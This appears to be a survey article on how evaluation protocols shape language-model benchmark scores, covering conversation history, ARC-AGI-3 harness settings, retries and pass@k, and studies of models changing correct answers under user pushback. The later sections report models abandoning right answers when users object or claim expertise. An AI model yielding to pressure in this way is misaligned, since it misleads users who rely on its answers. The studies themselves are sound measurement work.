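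A conversation history written by someone else can make a test easier in another way. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021) examined benchmarks in which people had written a series of questions, each based on the correct answers so far. If the correct answer was "Ilse Marrant", the next question might be "Where was she born?" If the model had answered "Tomas Reve", that question would no longer fit the conversation. Scores fell when models saw their own answers instead of the correct ones, partly because of such mismatches. But the results of the usual method, which shows models the correct answers, disagreed with the judgements of people who had talked to the models.

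How much a model's earlier answers affect its accuracy also depends on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) had a model play the controller over 36 turns. With short prompts, it did equally well whether it saw its own earlier messages or the real controller's. With one overly detailed prompt, its performance collapsed within ten turns when it saw its own messages. It answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand over an aircraft, though it handed the aircraft over correctly when it saw the real messages. The real messages included wind speeds and pressure settings, and under every prompt, seeing them led the model to add made-up values of this kind to its own messages.

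The same text can affect a model differently depending on whether it appears in the model's own output or comes from outside. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested this by placing the same errors in both positions. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which summarises these results, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average failure rate by 89.3%, so the models mostly had the necessary knowledge but did not use it.

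Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes. The training made the models much more accurate after such mistakes, but did not reliably help them improve their own answers over several attempts. A planted mistake can mislead a model that knows the right answer, whereas a model's own mistake may mean that it doesn't know.

### Many benchmark items in one session

Evaluators sometimes run a whole benchmark in one conversation, especially when they test a chatbot through its website. The model then sees all its earlier answers. Most evaluators prevent this by starting a new session for each item, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) did for each trial.

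*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested Claude Haiku and ChatGPT Instant on 200 items from BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between asking all the items in a single session and starting a fresh session for each one. However, with about 600 answers per condition, the experiment could have missed a difference of about four percentage points.

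Carry-over probably depends on how similar the items are. When Kwan and colleagues inserted up to six unrelated exchanges before a task, the five models' scores changed little, some rising and some falling. When they inserted the exchanges between a document and the questions about it, every model except GPT-4 did worse. The random labels in their classification test lowered scores far more than unrelated exchanges did, because the earlier items were of the same kind as the new one. A weak model that answers hundreds of similar questions in one session likewise sees many wrong answers to items like the new one.

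How much an earlier answer affects the next one also depends on the type of behaviour. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept the question the same and varied what the model had done just before. Refusing to answer and agreeing with the user carried over strongly to the next reply, but inventing facts carried over only weakly. A safety benchmark may therefore need fresh sessions even more than a factual one.

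Some benchmarks use one session on purpose. *Beyond Prompts* (2024) mixes all its tests into one long conversation to measure whether a model can remember information while working on other things.

### Worked examples written as turns

Evaluators can put solved examples in the same message as the question, or format them as earlier turns so that the solutions look like the model's own answers.

For small models, where solved examples are placed can matter more than the examples themselves. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave four models two solved examples before each of 2,365 school science questions, using four wordings of the instructions. With the examples in the same message as the question, one model scored between 37% and 78%, depending on the wording. With the same examples as earlier turns in the conversation, it scored about 89% with every wording. Two others, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B,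 did worse with examples in the same message than with no examples, but better than with none when the examples were earlier turns. Falcon3-3B scored about 88% either way.

Larger models may be less sensitive. *CLEVA* (2023), a Chinese evaluation platform, found that the format made little difference to GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

The same choice arises when software sends a real conversation back to the model. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), three Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters scored about 6% to 8% higher on a tool-use test when the conversation history was in the model's own chat format than when the software pasted it all into one user message.

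## Keeping or discarding the model's reasoning between turns

In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, deleting the model's reasoning after every turn did no visible harm, because each reply contained the new total, which was all the next turn needed. In many agent tasks, though, the reply contains only an action, and what the model has worked out is in its reasoning. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, show how much it can matter how a model's memory is handled in such tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another.

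### What can happen to the reasoning

A test harness often can't read the reasoning that a model writes before replying, and can then carry it into the next turn only by using a feature of the developer's API. With OpenAI's Responses API, for example, the harness sends the ID of the previous response, and the service restores the reasoning that led to it.

Suppose a model in a puzzle game presses a key and sees a wall move. It reasons that the key switches all the blue walls on and off, plans four moves, and replies "ACTION3". If the harness keeps this reasoning, the model can make the second move of its plan at the next turn. Otherwise, it sees only the earlier grids and "ACTION3", and has to work out the rule and the plan again.

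Kept reasoning takes up space in the context window, which a long game eventually fills. A harness can then drop the oldest messages (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). A summary also loses details. OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the example of a debugging session in which the summary leaves out why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI has therefore given its coding agent, Codex, an experimental alternative in which Astra keeps running notes and can search its earlier context windows.

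### The games and how they are scored

The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. At each turn, the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses an action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first works as a tutorial. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

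The score depends on the number of actions, not on the amount of thinking. If the median person who completed a level needed h actions and the model needed a, its score for the level is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and an unfinished level gets 0. (The foundation's own equation puts the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scoring software, gives the formula above.)

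Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, level l has weight l, so a model that completes the first k levels gets

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

If a model completes the first three of a game's five levels as efficiently as the median person, it scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, on that game. If it needs twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

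The foundation deliberately gave the models very little software. In the prompt, it told them that they were playing a game, that the goal was to win, and that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.5%.

The prompt affected models differently. ARC Prize reported in a thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026), that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, replied with only an action, so they carried forward nothing but their moves. ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to state that models could pass on context, but did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000.

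### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and two weeks later Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI then looked through Sol's attempts to find out why it scored so low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves with brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them.

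Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also removed the oldest messages, which in these games include those from the tutorial level. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit within the limit. In ARC Prize's June test, Claude Opus 4.8 spent about 490 actions on one level of a game.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games through its Responses API with retained reasoning and compaction. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% while writing about a sixth as many output tokens. It thought for less time before each action because it no longer had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

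The two settings together produced the 25-point gain. OpenAI also set the context limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, but says this made little difference because almost all the text is grids, which take one token per character.

It is correct to say that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled, from 13.3% to 38.3%, because both figures come from the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games. Some coverage mixed the two sets. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which is an official score, and ARC Prize never takes its official scores from the public games.

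It is unclear whether Sol with its new settings would have beaten Opus 5 on the semi-private games. If the settings multiplied Sol's score by the same factor as on the public games, it would reach about 22% and stay behind. If they added the same 25 points, it would reach about 33% and take the lead. It is also unclear which set is harder. The benchmark paper describes the public games as easier, and Sol did score higher on them, but ARC Prize later called them harder in its testing policy.

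### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize ran the comparison itself on the semi-private games. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, distinguishes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction.

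| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gap in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
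| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely quoted figures, 62.7% for $26,000 and 99.9% for $19,000, are each harness's best result and come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so the 1.3-point difference between 98.6% and 99.9% may be chance, but gaps of 36 points or more are not.

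With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how long it reasoned, but with the Provider Adapter, all six scores fell within about three points of one another. A model that has to reconstruct the game at every turn probably needs long reasoning just to recover what it had already worked out.

Retained reasoning seems to explain only part of the Provider Adapter's effect. In the bottom row, where effort was set to "none", Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Much of that gain must come from something else in the adapter, most likely the way it handles long histories.

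Astra also did better with the Standard harness at "none" effort than at "low". Perhaps with private reasoning turned off, the model reasons more in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it reasons privately and the harness discards that reasoning. Each setting was run only once, so this is a guess.

The Provider Adapter was cheaper at every setting. Across the public and semi-private games, it used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved. Its runs were about 3.7 times as fast overall.

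When Astra had to choose what to remember, it invented a compact shorthand for noting positions, rules and unfinished plans. One note used a few symbols to record the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing.

### The launch figures and what had changed

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. According to a footnote, Astra ran with the Responses API harness, and its settings did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The table thus compared models under different protocols. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat.

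The 92.1 points between Sol and Astra can be split in the same way as any other gap between scores from different protocols:

$$99.9-7.8=(62.7-7.8)+(99.9-62.7)=54.9+37.2$$

Replacing Sol with Astra accounts for 54.9 points with the Standard harness, and then moving Astra to the Provider Adapter accounts for 37.2 points. The split could also be calculated by moving Sol to the Provider Adapter first and then replacing it with Astra. That would require Sol's score with the adapter on the semi-private games, but ARC Prize's *Results* page still lists only the 7.78% from July.

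This calculation assumes that the Standard harness stayed the same between July and September. The descriptions from the two months are compatible. OpenAI's July post describes a record of moves with brief notes, and ARC Prize's September post describes notes that the model chooses to keep. Neither the September post nor the testing policy mentions a change.

The documented revisions came earlier and applied to both Sol and Astra. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records the new prompt in June and a change to the scoring on 14 April. The scoring change moved the human baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. If the second-best player needed 15 actions and the median player 20, a model that needed 30 would have scored 25% under the old rule and 44% under the new one.

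The spending limit is more likely to have distorted the comparison. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, and after Opus 4.8 exceeded that amount in June, the foundation announced a fixed maximum per game. Astra's runs with the Standard harness cost between $26,098 and $49,791. If the limit cut any of Sol's games short in July, some of the 54.9 points come from Astra's larger budget.

OpenAI also revised its announcement. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's reported rate of invented facts on an internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. One competitor's reported mathematics score fell by almost ten points, then rose by about half that amount.

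The ARC-AGI-3 figure changed before publication. The draft that journalists received gave 98.6%, which matches Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, while the published table gives the 99.9% Astra scored at high effort. The higher figure follows OpenAI's stated rule of reporting each model's best score at any effort. But taking the best of six single runs slightly favours a model with six runs over one with fewer. Opus 5 had only one run, at high effort, because ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) evaluation had a short testing window.

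### A ranking that depends on the harness

By November, the harness could decide which model came first.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% (harness inferred) |

The 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from ARC Prize, as quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) confirms that Astra's 100% required a provider adapter. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably also with an adapter, since the score is so far above 79%.

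Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points with the Standard harness but trails it by 2.3 points with the adapters. Comparing Fable's score from the Standard harness with Astra's from the adapter would show Astra 21 points ahead.

The adapter scores are also too close to 100% to distinguish strong models well. On the same results page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 99.09% and the original GPT-6 scores 99.95%. The Standard scores are farther apart, but part of that spread may reflect how well each model writes notes for itself rather than how well it works out the games.

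### A common interface or the model's own

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it tests every model under the same conditions. Each model gets all the information it needs to solve a game and has to decide for itself what to write down. The foundation argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with these conditions, and that a shared interface allows direct comparisons between companies.

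The foundation also has good reason to distrust special software. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one, but on another it scored 0% both ways. The foundation concluded that a model's results with a harness tuned to particular games are weak evidence of how it handles new ones.

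Tuned harnesses can produce much higher scores than OpenAI's two settings did. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Their procedure also reran any game that scored below 80, at a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result.

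OpenAI did not develop retained reasoning and compaction for ARC-AGI-3. It trained its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and they run that way in ChatGPT and Codex. Deleting the reasoning therefore tests the models under conditions that they were not trained for and that users of those products do not encounter. OpenAI says it had already traced surprisingly low scores on other public benchmarks to generic harnesses that dropped reasoning messages, but it doesn't name those benchmarks.

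Keeping the reasoning also brings a model's test conditions closer to a person's. ARC Prize aims to use the same test procedure for humans and models, and human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The foundation similarly argues against letting models run code, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

Using the same interface for every model can still favor some of them. As the June thread showed, one prompt led some models to write notes and others to write almost none. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether the harness used an older, OpenAI-style interface that lacked features already present in Claude's. If it did, the harness gave Claude models a better memory than OpenAI's models, which accounts for some of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July.

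On the other hand, a score from testing a model "as deployed" depends on a product that keeps changing. OpenAI recommended compaction in July, but by September it was planning to replace compaction in Codex with notes and searchable history. Developers who build on the older interface, or who move a task between companies' models, may also work under conditions closer to the Standard ones. For them, a model that records its own findings well has a practical advantage that does not show up in the adapter scores.

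François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general API settings available to every user. He said that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

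The two sides can use those scores to answer their separate questions, but not to determine why the Provider Adapter helps so much. OpenAI's July experiment and ARC Prize's September experiment each changed retained reasoning and compaction together. Separating their effects would require running one model on the same games with retained reasoning alone, with compaction alone, with both and with neither.

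## Second attempts, hints and challenges

The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses changed what a model could remember between moves. A protocol can also let a model retry a question after a mistake, which can raise its score even if it is only guessing.

Suppose a question has four options, and the software replies "wrong, try again" after every wrong answer. A model that guesses at random, but never repeats a rejected option, is right on the first turn 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases it has three options left, so the second guess adds 0.75 × 1/3, or 25 percentage points. The third guess adds another 25 points (0.5 × 1/2), and if the model needs a fourth turn, only the right option remains.

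| Turns | Guesser that avoids rejected options | Guesser that cannot see its earlier attempts | Model that is right 80% of the time at first, then guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 44% | 87% |
| 3 | 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 4 | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Extra turns also shrink the measured differences between models. The model that starts at 80% leads the first guesser by 55 points after one turn and by 18 after three, and the two are tied after four. On a yes-or-no question, a model can work out the answer after being told "wrong" once.

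Ruling out wrong answers helps far less when the possible answers are unlimited, and some models don't do it. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined a model whose reinforcement learning had covered only single-turn problems. In nearly 70% of the cases where the model failed a question five turns in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time.

### Independent attempts and pass@k

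Evaluators can also start afresh for each attempt, so that no attempt affects another. They then often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is right. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard estimate. Run n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

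The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only failures. With ten attempts, three of them correct, there are 120 ways to pick three attempts, and 35 of them contain no correct answer. Pass@3 is therefore 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)³ gives 66%, and on average it underestimates the true value.

The model in this example is right 30% of the time. The 71% figure is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among the three. A programmer with a good set of tests can do that, but a person asking about an unfamiliar subject usually can't.

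With enough attempts, pass@k also rewards guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. Picking one of the 30 at random on each attempt would give a pass@100 of about 97%. Qwen2.5-7B reached 100% with 8,192 attempts. For the same reason, *MaP* (2025) uses pass@k for code and mathematics but not for multiple-choice questions.

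Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a set proportion of its attempts. Suppose model A is right half the time on every problem, while model B is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. Both average 50%. Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts is right, is 87.5% for A and 50% for B. With a threshold of 80% of attempts, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%. In their experiments on integration problems, the choice of metric changed the ranking of two training methods. The method with the highest average accuracy (59.7%) solved 48.7% of the problems in at least 80% of attempts, whereas another method averaged 58.6% and solved 56.3% that reliably.

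The formula also gives meaningless results if n is not a number of independent attempts. Another paper called *Beyond Pass@k*, by Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), describes software that sets n to the number of tests in a single submission. A program that passes four of its ten tests has failed the task, yet with n = 10, c = 4 and k = 5 the formula gives 97.6%. The paper calls this current practice, but its demonstrations use synthetic data in the researchers' own evaluation framework, so it is unclear how many published scores contain the error.

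### Which answer gets the mark

When a model answers several times in one conversation, the evaluator has to choose which answer to mark. Suppose the right answer to the botanist question is Velden, and a model answers Ostrand, Velden, Ostrand, Ostrand and then Velden.

| Rule | Answer marked | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ostrand | Wrong |
| Last | Velden | Right |
| Best | Velden | Right |
| Majority | Ostrand (three of five) | Wrong |

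Only the "best" rule needs the answer key to choose an answer. Under it, further turns can raise the score but never lower it, which is why it inflated the scores of the gradual conversations in Laban and colleagues' study. The result under the "last" rule depends on when the conversation ends, since the model would have failed if the conversation had stopped one turn earlier.

A protocol that stops at the first correct answer is in effect using the "best" rule, even if it is described as marking the last answer. *Feedback Friction* (2025) used such a protocol, giving models up to ten attempts with hints based on the correct answer. The paper points out that accuracy could not fall, because the software retried only wrong answers.

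### What the next message gives away

The message between two attempts can contain very different amounts of information.

- With no feedback, the software only repeats the question.
- A bare request to reconsider, such as "review your answer", contains no information about correctness if it follows every answer.
- A true signal that the answer was wrong rules out that answer.
- Test results and error messages also help to locate the mistake. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) gives models compiler errors, crashes, wrong outputs, and notices that a program exceeded its time or memory limit, for up to ten rounds.
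- A false challenge tells the model that a right answer is wrong. It may also suggest a wrong alternative or claim that an expert disagrees.

The wording of a follow-up message matters less than the rule for sending it. "Are you sure?" gives no information about whether an answer is right if the software sends it after every answer, but it indicates a mistake if the software sends it only after wrong ones. Sending it only after wrong answers improves the score even if the model doesn't know the rule, because the model is never asked to reconsider a right answer.

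### Self-correction with and without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that early reports of models correcting their own reasoning came from experiments that used the answer key to decide when to stop. When they did the same on CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after two rounds of correction. Replacing the corrections with random picks from the remaining options would have given 87.9%. For GPT-4, random picks would have given 91.0%, compared with 85.5% for the model's own corrections.

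The models then reviewed every answer without the answer key. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8% on CommonSenseQA, and GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on a sample of 200 school arithmetic problems. The review prompt asked the models to find problems with their answers, which may have led them to change correct ones.

Newer models do better, especially on tasks where they can check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had models revise their answers without outside feedback. One task was SAT, a logic problem in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a formula is true. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. None of the five models changed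 a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

On expert-level multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, rose only from 34.2% to 35.4% after it revised its answers. The model corrected wrong answers on 10.6% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 9.3%. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models gain less because they already correct themselves while reasoning. They compared each revised answer only with the model's first answer, so some of the gains could come from the extra computation. A comparison with one longer attempt would show how much the revision itself adds.

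### When the same challenge follows every answer

A challenge that follows every answer can both repair and spoil answers. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers that it then corrects, and k the share of right answers that it abandons. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta=(1-a)c-ak$$

Accuracy rises if a is below c/(c + k). A challenge can therefore help a model on hard questions and hurt it on easy ones, even if c and k stay the same.

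Lee asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and told them after every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" None of the models used a separate thinking mode, so any reasoning had to fit in the visible reply. Qwen3-4B answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and got 66% right at first. When its reply to the challenge was limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. When the limit was 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

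Elimination alone can't explain that rise. A model that always switched to another option at random would correct a third of its wrong answers but abandon every right one. Qwen3-4B changed its wrong answers much more often than its right ones, so it must have had some ability to tell them apart.

At those rates, the break-even accuracy is 76%. If the model had started at 85%, the same challenge would have lowered its accuracy by about 5 points.

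### How often models abandon right answers

Many studies report a single flip rate, the share of answers that change, which mixes corrections with mistakes. *FIGS* (2026) examined this problem in the benchmark SYCON Bench, using scenarios in which the user had a good reason to object. Of the 25 flips the benchmark counted, 14 were correct updates. The rates below count only answers that were right before the challenge.

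*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) challenged nine reasoning models over eight rounds. The challenges came in random order and included a plain "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim of expertise and a specific wrong answer. The table shows how many answers were right at first and how many of those became wrong at least once.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong at least once | Share |
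|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 | 5.7% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 | 13.2% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 | 16.1% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 | 40.4% |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 | 52.3% |

Claude 4.5 had the highest accuracy before the challenges and abandoned the most answers. It often returned to the right answer later, so its average accuracy over the eight rounds was still 86.3%. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model, while claiming expertise was generally the least effective.

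The researchers challenged only answers that were right at first. Several models had higher accuracy during the challenges than before them, including GPT-5.1, which went from 82.6% to 98.9%, but the second figure leaves out the questions the model first got wrong. These increases therefore can't show that the models recovered from errors, although the researchers interpret them that way.

Reasoning doesn't fully protect the final answer either. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found cases in which a model under pressure still reasoned its way to the right answer but then gave a different one.

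More recent models also differ widely in how often they reject correct work when told it is wrong. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 200 engineering problems about the forces in trusses. It then showed each model a correct student solution, with a message from the student insisting that the solution was wrong and that the student's friends, professor and textbook all disagreed with it. Gemini 4 Argon had solved 190 of the problems itself and rejected the correct solution on 1.6% of those. GLM-5.3-Flash had solved 148 and rejected the correct solution on half of them. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked second at solving the problems but seventh at confirming correct work.

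The models were judging a student's work, so these rates don't show how often they would keep their own answers when challenged. Apostolakis and colleagues also didn't test correct work with a neutral question, so the student's insistence may not explain every rejection.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, did include such a control. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, then subtracted the rate of changed answers without the objection from the rate with it. The subtraction matters because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on longer arithmetic problems without any objection.

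In the same arithmetic test, an objection had opposite effects on two models, though a single flip rate would have made both look easy to sway. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, by 51 points when the user stated the opposite answer as an opinion. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any new work, and it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

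The wording of the objection can also change how models rank by sensitivity to it. Across ten models and a set of moral questions, the ranking by sensitivity to an opposing opinion barely correlated with the ranking by sensitivity to a plain objection.

Among small models, size seems to affect how a model responds to pushback. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the models abandoned about 42% and 43% of their right answers under pushback, and corrected only 17 and 19 of 136 wrong ones. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) extended the work to eight models and found that the rates of abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones became about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also shows that the effect of different kinds of pushback can depend on what counts as abandoning an answer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, plain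 pushback produced more wrong answers than emotional pushback did. When the count also included replies that dropped the right answer without committing to another, emotional pushback had the larger effect, although that difference could be chance.

### Asking again without supplying an answer

If a model doesn't know a fact, asking again shouldn't help. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this hypothesis using trivia questions with short, open-ended answers. Tran committed to the models, messages and decision rule before collecting the data, and used only questions that a model had answered wrongly both at first and when asked again. The results would count against the hypothesis for a model if any message that did not name an answer corrected at least 15% of these errors.

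The table gives the percentage of errors repaired at the third turn.

| Model | Errors tested | Asked again | New chat | Option to abstain | Open prompt, no answer named | Right answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 230 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 92 |

No message without an answer reached a 15% repair rate under the planned scoring. This result is weakest for the open prompt, where a different way of marking the answers put Llama's repair rate at exactly 15%. However, 9 of Llama's 24 repairs were on questions that this marking counted as right from the start. Mistral's 72% is too high because the software gave credit when the model named the right answer but rejected it. A closer reading lowered the figure to 55%.

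The test's design made some of the low rates almost inevitable. The models always chose the most likely next word, so a new chat with the same question would normally produce the same wrong answer. The repeated request also included instructions to answer briefly and not to change the answer unless sure it was wrong. Tran notes that no message included a request for step-by-step reasoning, so the test doesn't rule out that more reasoning would help.

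This probably explains part of the difference from Lee's results, where Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of its errors. Lee's models could reason at length and see four options, one of them correct. Tran's models had to recall a name or a fact, and the selection had already removed the errors that were easiest to correct.

Adding a retrieved sentence corrected 67% to 76% of the errors when the sentence contained the answer, and 2% to 12% when it didn't.

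In a separate exploratory test, Tran told Qwen2.5-7B "I think that's wrong" after each of 200 trivia answers. The model abandoned 71 of its 119 right answers and corrected 12 of its 81 wrong ones.

### Knowledge, error detection and resistance to pressure

First-answer accuracy without feedback is the most direct of these measures of what a model knows or can work out. Pass@k shows whether the model can produce the right answer, provided that k guesses would be unlikely to include it. Accuracy after "wrong, try again" measures knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of a guesser who starts from the same first-turn score.

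An evaluator can measure error detection by sending the same neutral request after every answer and comparing how often the model changes wrong answers with how often it changes right ones. A model that changes both equally often shows no sign of detecting its errors, even if its accuracy rises. To measure resistance to pressure, the evaluator can compare the share of right answers the model keeps after a false challenge with the share it keeps after a neutral request.

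*TrussTutor-Bench* shows how much a model's scores on these abilities can differ. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved, of planted early errors it located after a neutral question, and of correct solutions it confirmed when the student insisted they were wrong.

| Model | Solved | Located the error | Confirmed correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5 | 100 | 90.5 |
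| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0 | 92.6 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5 | 91.4 | 76.0 |

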